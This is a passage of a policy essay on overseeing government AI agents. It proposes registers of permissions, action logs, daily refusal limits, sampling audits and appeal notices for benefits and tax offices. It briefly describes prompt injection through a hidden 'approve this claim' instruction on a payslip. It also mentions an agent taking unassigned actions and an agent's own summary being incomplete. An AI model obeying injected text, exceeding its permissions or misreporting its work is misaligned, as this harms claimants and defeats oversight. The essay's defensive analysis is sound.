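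Any ban should also apply before launch, because a court might be reluctant to halt a fraud tool that thousands of caseworkers already use. The Dakota Access oil pipeline, for example, had been operating since 2017 when a judge ruled in 2020 that the government should have prepared a full environmental statement. He cancelled the permission to cross under a lake and ordered the company to empty the pipeline. An appeals court upheld the ruling on the statement and the cancellation but overturned the shutdown, and the oil kept flowing.

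### Council votes and police disclosures

Some American cities give the decision to elected politicians instead. Under Oakland's 2018 surveillance ordinance, city departments need the council's approval before they acquire or use surveillance technology. A privacy commission reviews the proposal first, the department reports on the technology every year, and people can sue over violations. This is close to what Bovens means by accountability, since the council is a specific forum that can ask questions and refuse permission.

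A vote only helps if the council has time to consider each technology. San Diego's 2022 ordinance also covered technology already in use, and the city had to extend its deadline because it had hundreds of tools to review. In San Francisco, voters weakened the approval rule in 2024 by allowing police to use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy. Enforceable rules can therefore lose political support, particularly when they delay the police.

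New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police department to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology. For a new technology, the department must post a draft at least 90 days before use and accept public comments. The city's inspector general for the police audits compliance every year. If a policy is poor, however, neither the inspector general nor the city council can stop the police from using the technology on that ground.

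The department published 36 policies in 2021. In November 2022 the inspector general found that it had largely complied with the wording of the act, but had grouped different technologies under single policies and relied on general, repeated language. This made the policies less useful to the public and so vague that the inspector general could hardly audit whether officers followed them.

Part of the problem was that the act required the police to discuss possible unequal effects of the policy on protected groups, not of the technology. The department could therefore write about its rules against discrimination without addressing whether face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups. In 2025 the council voted to tighten the act. The inspector general's report probably helped, which suggests that an audit can lead to better rules even when the auditor cannot impose a penalty. But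 the change took more than two years, and the police could use the technologies throughout.

### Defensive paperwork and delay

The main objection to enforceable assessments is that officials will write them for judges. Environmental impact statements lend this some support. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that final statements published from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, and that those completed from 2010 to 2018 took an average of four and a half years. An AI supplier might replace its model several times in that period. Important risks can be hard to find in a long document, and delay hurts people who would benefit from a good tool.

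Ruple and Race, two American legal scholars, estimated that opponents sue over only about one in 450 decisions under the environmental statute. This doesn't refute the objection, because an agency may write 661 pages to avoid being sued. But a law can be enforceable without requiring a long document for every project. Full statements make up less than 1 percent of environmental reviews, and about 95 percent of projects go through a much shorter exemption process.

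Officials also write badly without the threat of a lawsuit. The New York police produced boilerplate under an act with almost no sanctions, and Australian agencies did the same under a policy with none. Documents seem to be short and vague when enforcement is weak, and long and cautious when it is strong. The long ones are more expensive, but they at least give an opponent something to test.

The objection is strongest against letting courts review the quality of every assessment, and much weaker against simple conditions, such as barring agencies from using unregistered tools. A register entry takes perhaps a day to write, and whether it exists is a matter of fact. Suppose an agency has 100 tools and a full assessment takes 60 working days. Assessing all of them would take 6,000 working days. If only ten could seriously affect people, fully assessing those and writing one-day entries for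 the other 90 would take 690.

Legislators could also reduce defensive writing by punishing concealment more than admitted faults. An office that writes "error rate not measured" should get a deadline to measure it. An office that knew its tool mostly flagged honest people, and left this out, should have to switch the tool off. If both faced the same penalty, lawyers would have good reason to advise the first office to disclose less.

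## What registers and assessments would need to cover AI agents

The benefits office's fraud tool produces a warning and leaves the rest to staff. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps with limited human direction. Given the same application, it could open the claimant's file, compare it with tax records, write to her for a missing payslip and suspend her payment until she replies. If the register entry covered only the agent's purpose and outputs, she could not learn from it which of these actions the agent can take, or which it took in her case.

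### Agents in government offices

In September, GAO (2025) still described agents as limited to specific purposes, such as software development and autonomous vehicles. Agencies have since begun to give them office work. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported in March that Google was introducing agents to automate routine jobs across the Pentagon's workforce of three million, starting on unclassified networks. The Defense Department is exempt from the federal AI inventory, so it does not have to list these agents there.

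Civilian agencies mostly seem to be at an earlier stage. FedTech (2026), a magazine owned by a technology vendor, names the Labor Department and the Postal Service among the agencies using agents for customer service. The State Department's chief information officer wants an agent that can tell employees how much leave they have and then file their requests in a different system, according to Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks*. FedScoop reports that the Social Security Administration has asked vendors what their agents can do, and a unit of Homeland Security is researching agents for software development.

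The British government chose Anthropic to build an optional assistant for its website, GOV.UK. *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company calls the assistant "agentic", although it will start by giving job seekers guidance on work, training and support. FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* describes it as part of a plan to use agents in national services. The GOV.UK team also has its own chatbot, and *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) envisages passing some users to a department's agent. Someone who gets a wrong answer might then have to work out which of two organisations gave it.

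These reports don't give a count of agents in use, because some describe plans and vendors use the word "agent" loosely. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across the US government in May 2026, but many of them may only ask a chatbot questions.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the pilot with the most at stake for the public. An official described it in November as help with "rote" tasks after the agency has flagged a possible fraud, according to Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. The research note Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) sets out the order of the work:

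1. Machine-learning models flag unusual tax returns.
2. The agency sorts the flagged returns and compares them with other data for signs of identity theft or fraud.
3. The agent will "build a case".
4. A person decides.

The note's title also raises the question of what the IRS must keep so that a taxpayer can ask what the agent left out. Suppose a return looks suspicious because the address and bank account are new, and the taxpayer had written to explain that she had moved after a divorce. If the agent includes the two discrepancies but misses the letter, the employee sees a case against her in which every statement is true, and has no reason to look for a letter.

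The IRS's records of its existing AI are patchy. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that the agency's inspector general found it tracked data-quality checks on high-impact models inconsistently. The agency has hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

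### Where the current forms fall short

OMB's inventory has one entry for each use of AI, which works when someone buys a tool for a particular job. With a general agent, an employee can create a new use by typing a new instruction. She might first ask it to draft a letter, which her agency may report collectively with other common uses. She might later ask it to check which claimants didn't answer last month's letter and close their files. That is a new use of the same product, but it involves no purchase or formal decision that would prompt a new entry.

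An agent's permissions also matter more than the agency's description of it. "Helps staff process claims" could describe an agent that can only read files or one that can stop a payment. OMB's 2025 form has fields for the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its vendor and its security authorisation, but none for what it can open, change, send or pay. The authorisation papers may contain some of this, but the public form only records whether an authorisation exists and names the system.

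Third, suppliers replace the underlying models quickly. According to its announcements, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. An agency that published its inventory in January and adopted each of these would have changed models three times before its next yearly filing. Expiring contracts can also force a change. Will reported that government-wide deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were due to expire at the end of September, although extensions were possible.

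A newer model will often be better, but the agency tested the old one. Even with the same instructions, an agent that used to ask claimants for a missing document might now infer the missing information from other papers. OMB requires agencies to name the vendor but not the model, so the register entry could remain unchanged.

The template for Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is somewhat better, since its detailed tier has fields for a model's name and version. When a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of AI systems, the minister, Ian Murray, pointed to the standard and its central repository (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). But the repository would not identify every department that needed a warning if researchers found a dangerous fault in a particular model, because an agent that only does internal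 work needs no record.

An agent may also take actions that nobody assigned to it. METR, an independent evaluator, reported on such a case in August 2026. Narrow permissions limit the damage such an agent can do, but a statement of its purpose is not evidence of what it did.

### When there are too few people to review the work

Agencies usually answer such worries by promising that a human will check. At a conference on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. He wanted AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

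This is one official's opinion, not the department's policy. He also said that agents should have "minimal privileges" and should run without a person only where the agency has good risk management and has analysed its networks. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of keeping humans involved. But Rojas acknowledged a shortage that other agencies also have. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its staff in 2025, and its head now wants an "AI-first IRS", according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026).

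A shortage of reviewers can make a promise of human review meaningless. Suppose the benefits office replaces its fraud tool with an agent that handles 20,000 claims a month and refuses 2,000 of them. A reviewer has about 140 working hours a month, so one person checking every refusal would have about four minutes for each.

| What staff review | Minutes each | Hours a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
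| Every claim, properly | 10 | 3,333 | 24 |
| Every claim, at a glance | 1 | 333 | 2 or 3 |
| Every refusal, thoroughly | 20 | 667 | 5 |

An office with three reviewers could choose the second option and truthfully write "a human reviews every decision" in the register. The third option protects claimants far better, though wrong approvals would need a separate check. The register should therefore record how many cases staff review and how long they spend on each, alongside the share of outputs they reject.

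More time would not by itself solve the IRS problem, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's argument can check whether it follows from the evidence presented, but not whether that evidence is complete. In at least some cases, the reviewer has to start from the original file.

### An entry for each deployment

An individual instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, is a better unit for overseeing agents than the product or the purpose. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each instance an identifier, as aviation does for individual aircraft. An investigator could use the identifier to find out which system acted, who is responsible for it and what is known about others of its type.

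An office that handles 20,000 claims a month could publish one entry for each deployment, since an entry for every session would be impractical. A deployment is a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions used for a particular job. The office would then record the deployment's identifier with each action in the agent's log and print it on each letter to a claimant. OMB currently allows agencies to delete the identifier column from their public inventories, which would make it harder to match a letter to an entry.

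An entry for the benefits agent might contain:

- **Job:** checks housing benefit claims and proposes or makes decisions.
- **Can read:** claim files, tax records, the address register.
- **Can change:** claim status and address. It cannot change bank details.
- **Can send:** requests for documents, decision letters.
- **Limits:** pauses if it refuses more than 150 claims in a day.
- **Model:** supplier, name and version, in use since 12 November.
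- **Human review:** staff read the full file for every refusal, for 20 minutes on average.
- **Last change to permissions:** the agent lost access to medical records on 3 October.

None of this requires much technical knowledge to write or read. A claimant could see that the agent had no access to her medical records and know to send the relevant ones herself.

The obvious objection is volume. If staff can set up agents themselves, an agency may soon have thousands, and an entry for each would bury the ones that matter. Sorting them by what they can do keeps the number down:

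| What the agent does | Example | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and drafts, with no part in decisions about people | Summarises policy papers | One grouped entry |
| Reads and drafts for a decision about a person | Assembles a fraud case | Own entry, short assessment |
| Changes a person's record or writes to her | Corrects an address | Own entry, short assessment |
| Pays, refuses or suspends | Stops a benefit | Own entry, full assessment before launch |

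If an office had 200 agents and 190 of them belonged in the top row, it would need 11 entries, one for the 190 together and one for each of the other 10. The row about assembling cases is necessary because permissions alone are a poor guide to an agent's influence on a decision. The IRS agent may turn out to have no power to change anything, yet the evidence it selects could decide the result.

How well an agency can describe a supplier's product depends on what the supplier discloses. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 agents from public information and found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 prominent agents and again found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. Agencies therefore need contracts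 that require suppliers to provide test results, notice of model changes and access to logs.

An agency can also refuse automatic model upgrades. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models so that it can trust their output, its director of federal IT management told the October conference, as Will reports. A benefits office could keep 500 old claims whose correct outcomes are known and run each new model on them before switching. If the new model got a different outcome on 25, staff would need to read only those 25. The office would then add the version, date and result to its register entry. It should also revise the entry when the agent's permissions change.

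### Assessing what an agent could do

Agencies' current assessments start from a system's purpose. For an AI agent, the team should also ask of each permission what the worst wrong action would be, how many people it could affect before anyone noticed, and whether the office could undo it. Even permission to correct addresses can lead to harm, because a wrong address could send the next decision letter to a stranger and cause the claimant to miss her deadline to object.

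The number of people wrongly refused depends on how quickly the office catches the error. The benefits agent normally refuses about 100 claims a day. Suppose a new model version misreads a common form and wrongly refuses another 100 a day. If the office relies on a monthly report, about 2,000 people will have wrongly lost their benefit over 20 working days before anyone checks. With the limit of 150 refusals a day, the agent would stop on the first day, after about 75 wrongful refusals. Ordinary variation would rarely trigger the limit, and setting it takes almost no effort.

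OMB already asks, in a multiple-choice question, whether a deployed high-impact use has an appropriate fail-safe. A "yes" could refer to the daily limit or to a telephone number that someone answers on weekdays. With a small change to the form, OMB could also ask what the fail-safe is and how many people a fault could affect before the fail-safe operates.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance for all organisations, takes a similar approach. It recommends limiting agents' access to tools and data in advance and requiring human approval before significant steps, such as irreversible actions. It also warns that people may trust an agent too much because it has worked well before. This advice is sensible but voluntary, and there is little evidence yet on what happens when agencies follow it. An assessment based on permissions would at least give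 auditors something definite to test. For example, if an agent isn't permitted to change bank details, an auditor can try to make it do so.

### Keeping a log of actions

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues paired identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. The daily limit is a simple kind of monitoring. A log serves the people who come later, such as an auditor or a claimant who appeals. For each claim, the benefits office would need to keep:

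- the model version and the deployment's identifier;
- every document the agent opened and every search it ran, including searches that found nothing;
- each change to a record, with the old and new values;
- each message it sent;
- each approval or rejection by a member of staff, with the time.

The log entries should come from the systems the agent used, not from the agent's own summary, which may be wrong or incomplete. The taxpayer who had moved could then check whether the agent ever opened her letter.

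American rules leave it uncertain whether an agency has to keep a record of what an AI agent did. In August 2026 the US National Archives, which regulates federal record-keeping, explained when AI material counts as a federal record, which an agency may destroy only on an approved schedule. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using AI does not in itself create a record. Whether material counts depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it or built it into its own systems.

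The memo lists five common uses: answering questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising text. In all of them a person makes a request and gets a text back. Applying the memo to an agent that builds a case gives uneven results:

| Material | Likely status under the memo |
|---|---|
| The finished case that an official relies on | A record |
| A log that the agency captures and uses in an investigation | A record |
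| A log that sits unopened in the AI system | Probably not a record, since "mere retention" is not enough |
| Searches and notes the agent used to write the case | Possibly an "intermediary" record, which the agency may destroy once the case exists |
| The commercial model itself | Not a record, unless the agency has significantly modified it |

The finished case has the strongest protection, while the material that would show what the agent left out has the weakest. That is reasonable for rough notes on a white paper, one of the memo's examples, but in a fraud case the material showing what was left out should have the stronger protection.

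Under the memo, agencies may keep more. Their record policies must protect the rights of people affected by government action, and anything they need to retain for legal reasons should count as a record. The National Archives suggests, for example, that an agency might preserve the prompts staff use to search for documents under a freedom-of-information request, as evidence of how they searched. The same reasoning applies to an agent that searches a taxpayer's file. But the National Archives leaves the decision to each agency, and an agency that expects appeals may prefer not to have the evidence. The National Archives may issue further guidance as new uses emerge, and a sentence there on agents that contribute to decisions about individuals would close most of the gap.

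The logs would need little storage. If the text of each log takes up 100 kilobytes, 20,000 claims a month need about two gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because a complete log would contain bank details and family circumstances that a thief or a curious official could misuse. South Wales Police deleted unmatched faces for good privacy reasons and then could not check its software for bias. A compromise would be to log references to documents instead of copies, restrict who can open the log, and delete each entry some months after the deadline for appeals, unless the case is under appeal or in an audit sample. The office would then have to keep the documents for as long as the entries that refer to them.

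### Checking 20,000 decisions a month

A log covers every claim, but nobody has time to read them all. The usual answer is a random sample. Suppose an auditor draws 300 of the month's 20,000 claims, examines each one thoroughly and finds no mistakes. That sounds like a clean bill of health. To see what it rules out, let p be the share of all claims that the agent gets wrong. The chance that 300 random claims contain no errors is

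(1 − p)^300.

If p is 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors is 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about one in twenty. Statisticians normally rule out error rates that would make the result less likely than that. So after a sample with no errors, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent, which still allows up to about 200 wrong decisions a month out of 20,000. As a quick rule, the upper limit after finding no errors in a sample of n is about 3/n, which also gives 1 percent here.

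The true number may well be zero, but a finding of no errors is also compatible with 200 people a month losing money they were entitled to, so the office should publish that upper limit along with the result. To bring the limit down to 20 wrong decisions a month, the auditor would need to find no errors in a sample of about 2,800 claims. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,400 hours a month instead of 150.

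Auditors usually gain more from choosing a better sample than from choosing a bigger one. Only 2,000 of the claims are refusals, so a random 300 contains about 30 of them. If the auditor finds no mistakes in those 30, the error rate among refusals could still be nearly 10 percent, or about 190 wrongful refusals. If the auditor takes all 300 from the refusals and again finds no mistakes, the limit falls to roughly 1 percent, or 20 people. This takes the same amount of work but reveals nothing about wrong approvals. Splitting the sample between refusals and approvals would cover both, but less precisely.

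An average error rate can also hide a higher rate in a small group. If 5 percent of claimants use a particular form, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them, and even if all 15 cases are free of errors, the group's error rate could still be 18 percent. Self-employed people, or people with two surnames, could have a serious problem for months before it appeared in the sample. The auditor should therefore check extra cases from groups that the assessment identified as at risk.

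The sample is informative only if it meets three conditions. Someone outside the team must choose the cases after the agent has finished with them. The reviewer must reach her own conclusion from the original documents before she sees the agent's. The count must restart whenever the model changes, because 300 decisions with no errors found under the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

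The office also has to define an error, because measured accuracy depends on whether errors are counted by issue or by claim. The US Department of Veterans Affairs reported that 94 percent of its decisions were accurate by issue but only 83 percent by claim, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). These figures do not isolate the effect of AI. A claim can involve several issues, and one mistake makes the whole claim wrong. With three issues per claim and independent errors, 94 percent by issue gives 0.94³ ≈ 83 percent by claim. Under the same assumption of independence, if an agent takes ten steps per claim and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, about 10 percent of claims contain a mistake. Claimants need the figure for whole claims, though suppliers will prefer to quote the 99 percent.

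Reversal rates take less work to publish, because the office already knows how many appeals succeed, but they are easy to misread. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 refused claimants appeal and 40 win. That is 40 percent of appeals and 2 percent of refusals, but neither figure is the share of refusals that were wrong. If a sample shows that share to be 5 percent, then 100 people were entitled to the benefit and, assuming that all 40 winners were among them, 60 did not receive it. Publishing the reversal rate with the error rate from the sample would show how many mistakes the appeal system misses.

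### Incidents, notice and appeal

Samples often miss rare faults, including severe ones. If an agent sends one claimant's medical file to another claimant, a monthly sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it. Offices therefore need a separate duty to report incidents. It could cover actions outside the agent's permissions, faults that affected more than a set number of people, and occasions when staff had to switch the agent off. The office could give the auditor the details at once and publish a short notice within a month. Offices will be tempted to dismiss incidents as glitches and not report them, which is another reason to punish concealment more than the fault itself.

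The people affected are often the first to notice a mistake, provided they know an agent was involved. A decision letter could include this notice: "A computer system collected the evidence for this decision. An official read your file and agreed with it. You can ask for a list of the documents the system used." If no official read the file, the office should have to say so instead. The letter would also include the identifier and a link to the register entry.

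An appeal does little good if the official who hears it sees only the case that the agent built, so she should also get the original file and the log. Logs also let agencies go back over past decisions, which none seems to have done in the corrections described earlier. Once an appeal reveals that the agent misreads a form, the office can search the log for every claim in which the agent opened that form and reopen them all without waiting for each person to complain. This would take months with human caseworkers, who rarely write down every document they looked at.

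### Costs and evidence

No government has tested these measures together on agents, so the evidence comes mostly from older systems. The costs below are rough guesses for the invented benefits office.

| Measure | Cost to the office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entry with permissions and model version | About a day for each deployment | Auditors have used inventory entries to choose what to examine; untested for agents |
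| Revision after a change | An hour or two, plus the test on old claims | Yearly American filings clearly miss changes; no trial of the alternative |
| Daily limits | Hours to set up | Simple arithmetic, if the agent cannot get around the limit |
| Action log | Little storage; staff time to protect and search it | In South Wales, deleted data made a bias check impossible |
| Independent sample of 300 | 150 hours a month | The statistics are well established; the result depends on honest selection |
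| Error and reversal rates | Very little once the sample exists | Rarely published, so their effect on agencies is unknown |
| Incident reports | A few days for each incident | Long use in aviation; little experience with government AI |
| Notice and appeal | A few sentences, then staff for extra appeals | Explanations raise trust in experiments; effect on successful appeals untested |

An office with the resources for only part of this should start with the log, the limits and the sample, because they produce facts about the agent's behaviour that an entry written by its owners cannot. The public entry should come next, since it takes few resources and outsiders need it to know what to ask for. Without a log or a sample, the entry would have the same weakness as existing registers, made worse because descriptions of agents go out of date faster.

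These checks would take a noticeable share of the savings. Reviewing refusals thoroughly and checking the monthly sample would take about 820 hours, or six members of staff. Handling 20,000 claims by hand at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, so the office would still save more than 90 percent of the work. If an agent saves money only when nobody checks it, the office has not shown that it saves anything, because wrongful refusals also have costs, which fall on claimants.

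### What to publish and what to keep for auditors

Agents add a new reason for secrecy. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document that an agent will read, such as "approve this claim" in white text on a payslip. Publishing full details of an agent's instructions, filters and tools would help people write such attacks, but knowing that the agent can change addresses, or that 5 percent of its refusals were wrong, would not help them much.

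| Information | Public | Person affected | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, responsible official, how to appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the agent can read, change, send and pay | In general terms | In general terms | Exact accounts and permissions |
| Model name, version and date of change | Yes, except for security and police tools | Yes | Yes |
| Error rate with its upper limit, reversal rate, time spent on review | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the sampled cases |
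| Impact assessment | Yes, with sensitive details removed | Yes | In full |
| Log of actions | No | Her own case, without fraud indicators or other people's data | In full |
| Instructions, filters and fraud thresholds | No | No | Yes |
| Incidents | Short notice | Full account if it affected her | In full, at once |

Whether to publish the model's version is the most finely balanced decision. An attacker who knows the version can practise on the same model. But he can often guess it from a contract notice, and an office that relies on his not knowing is poorly defended anyway. Publishing the version also gives outsiders the quickest way to tell when earlier test results no longer apply.

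The material in the right-hand column is useful to auditors only if they can get it without the agency's help. An agency that selects the logs for its auditor can leave things out, just as an agent can when it reports to an official. The contract with the supplier should therefore give the auditor direct access to the complete log, including for agents that the public register does not disclose. There is no good reason to exempt the Pentagon's agents from audits, even though they are excluded from the inventory.
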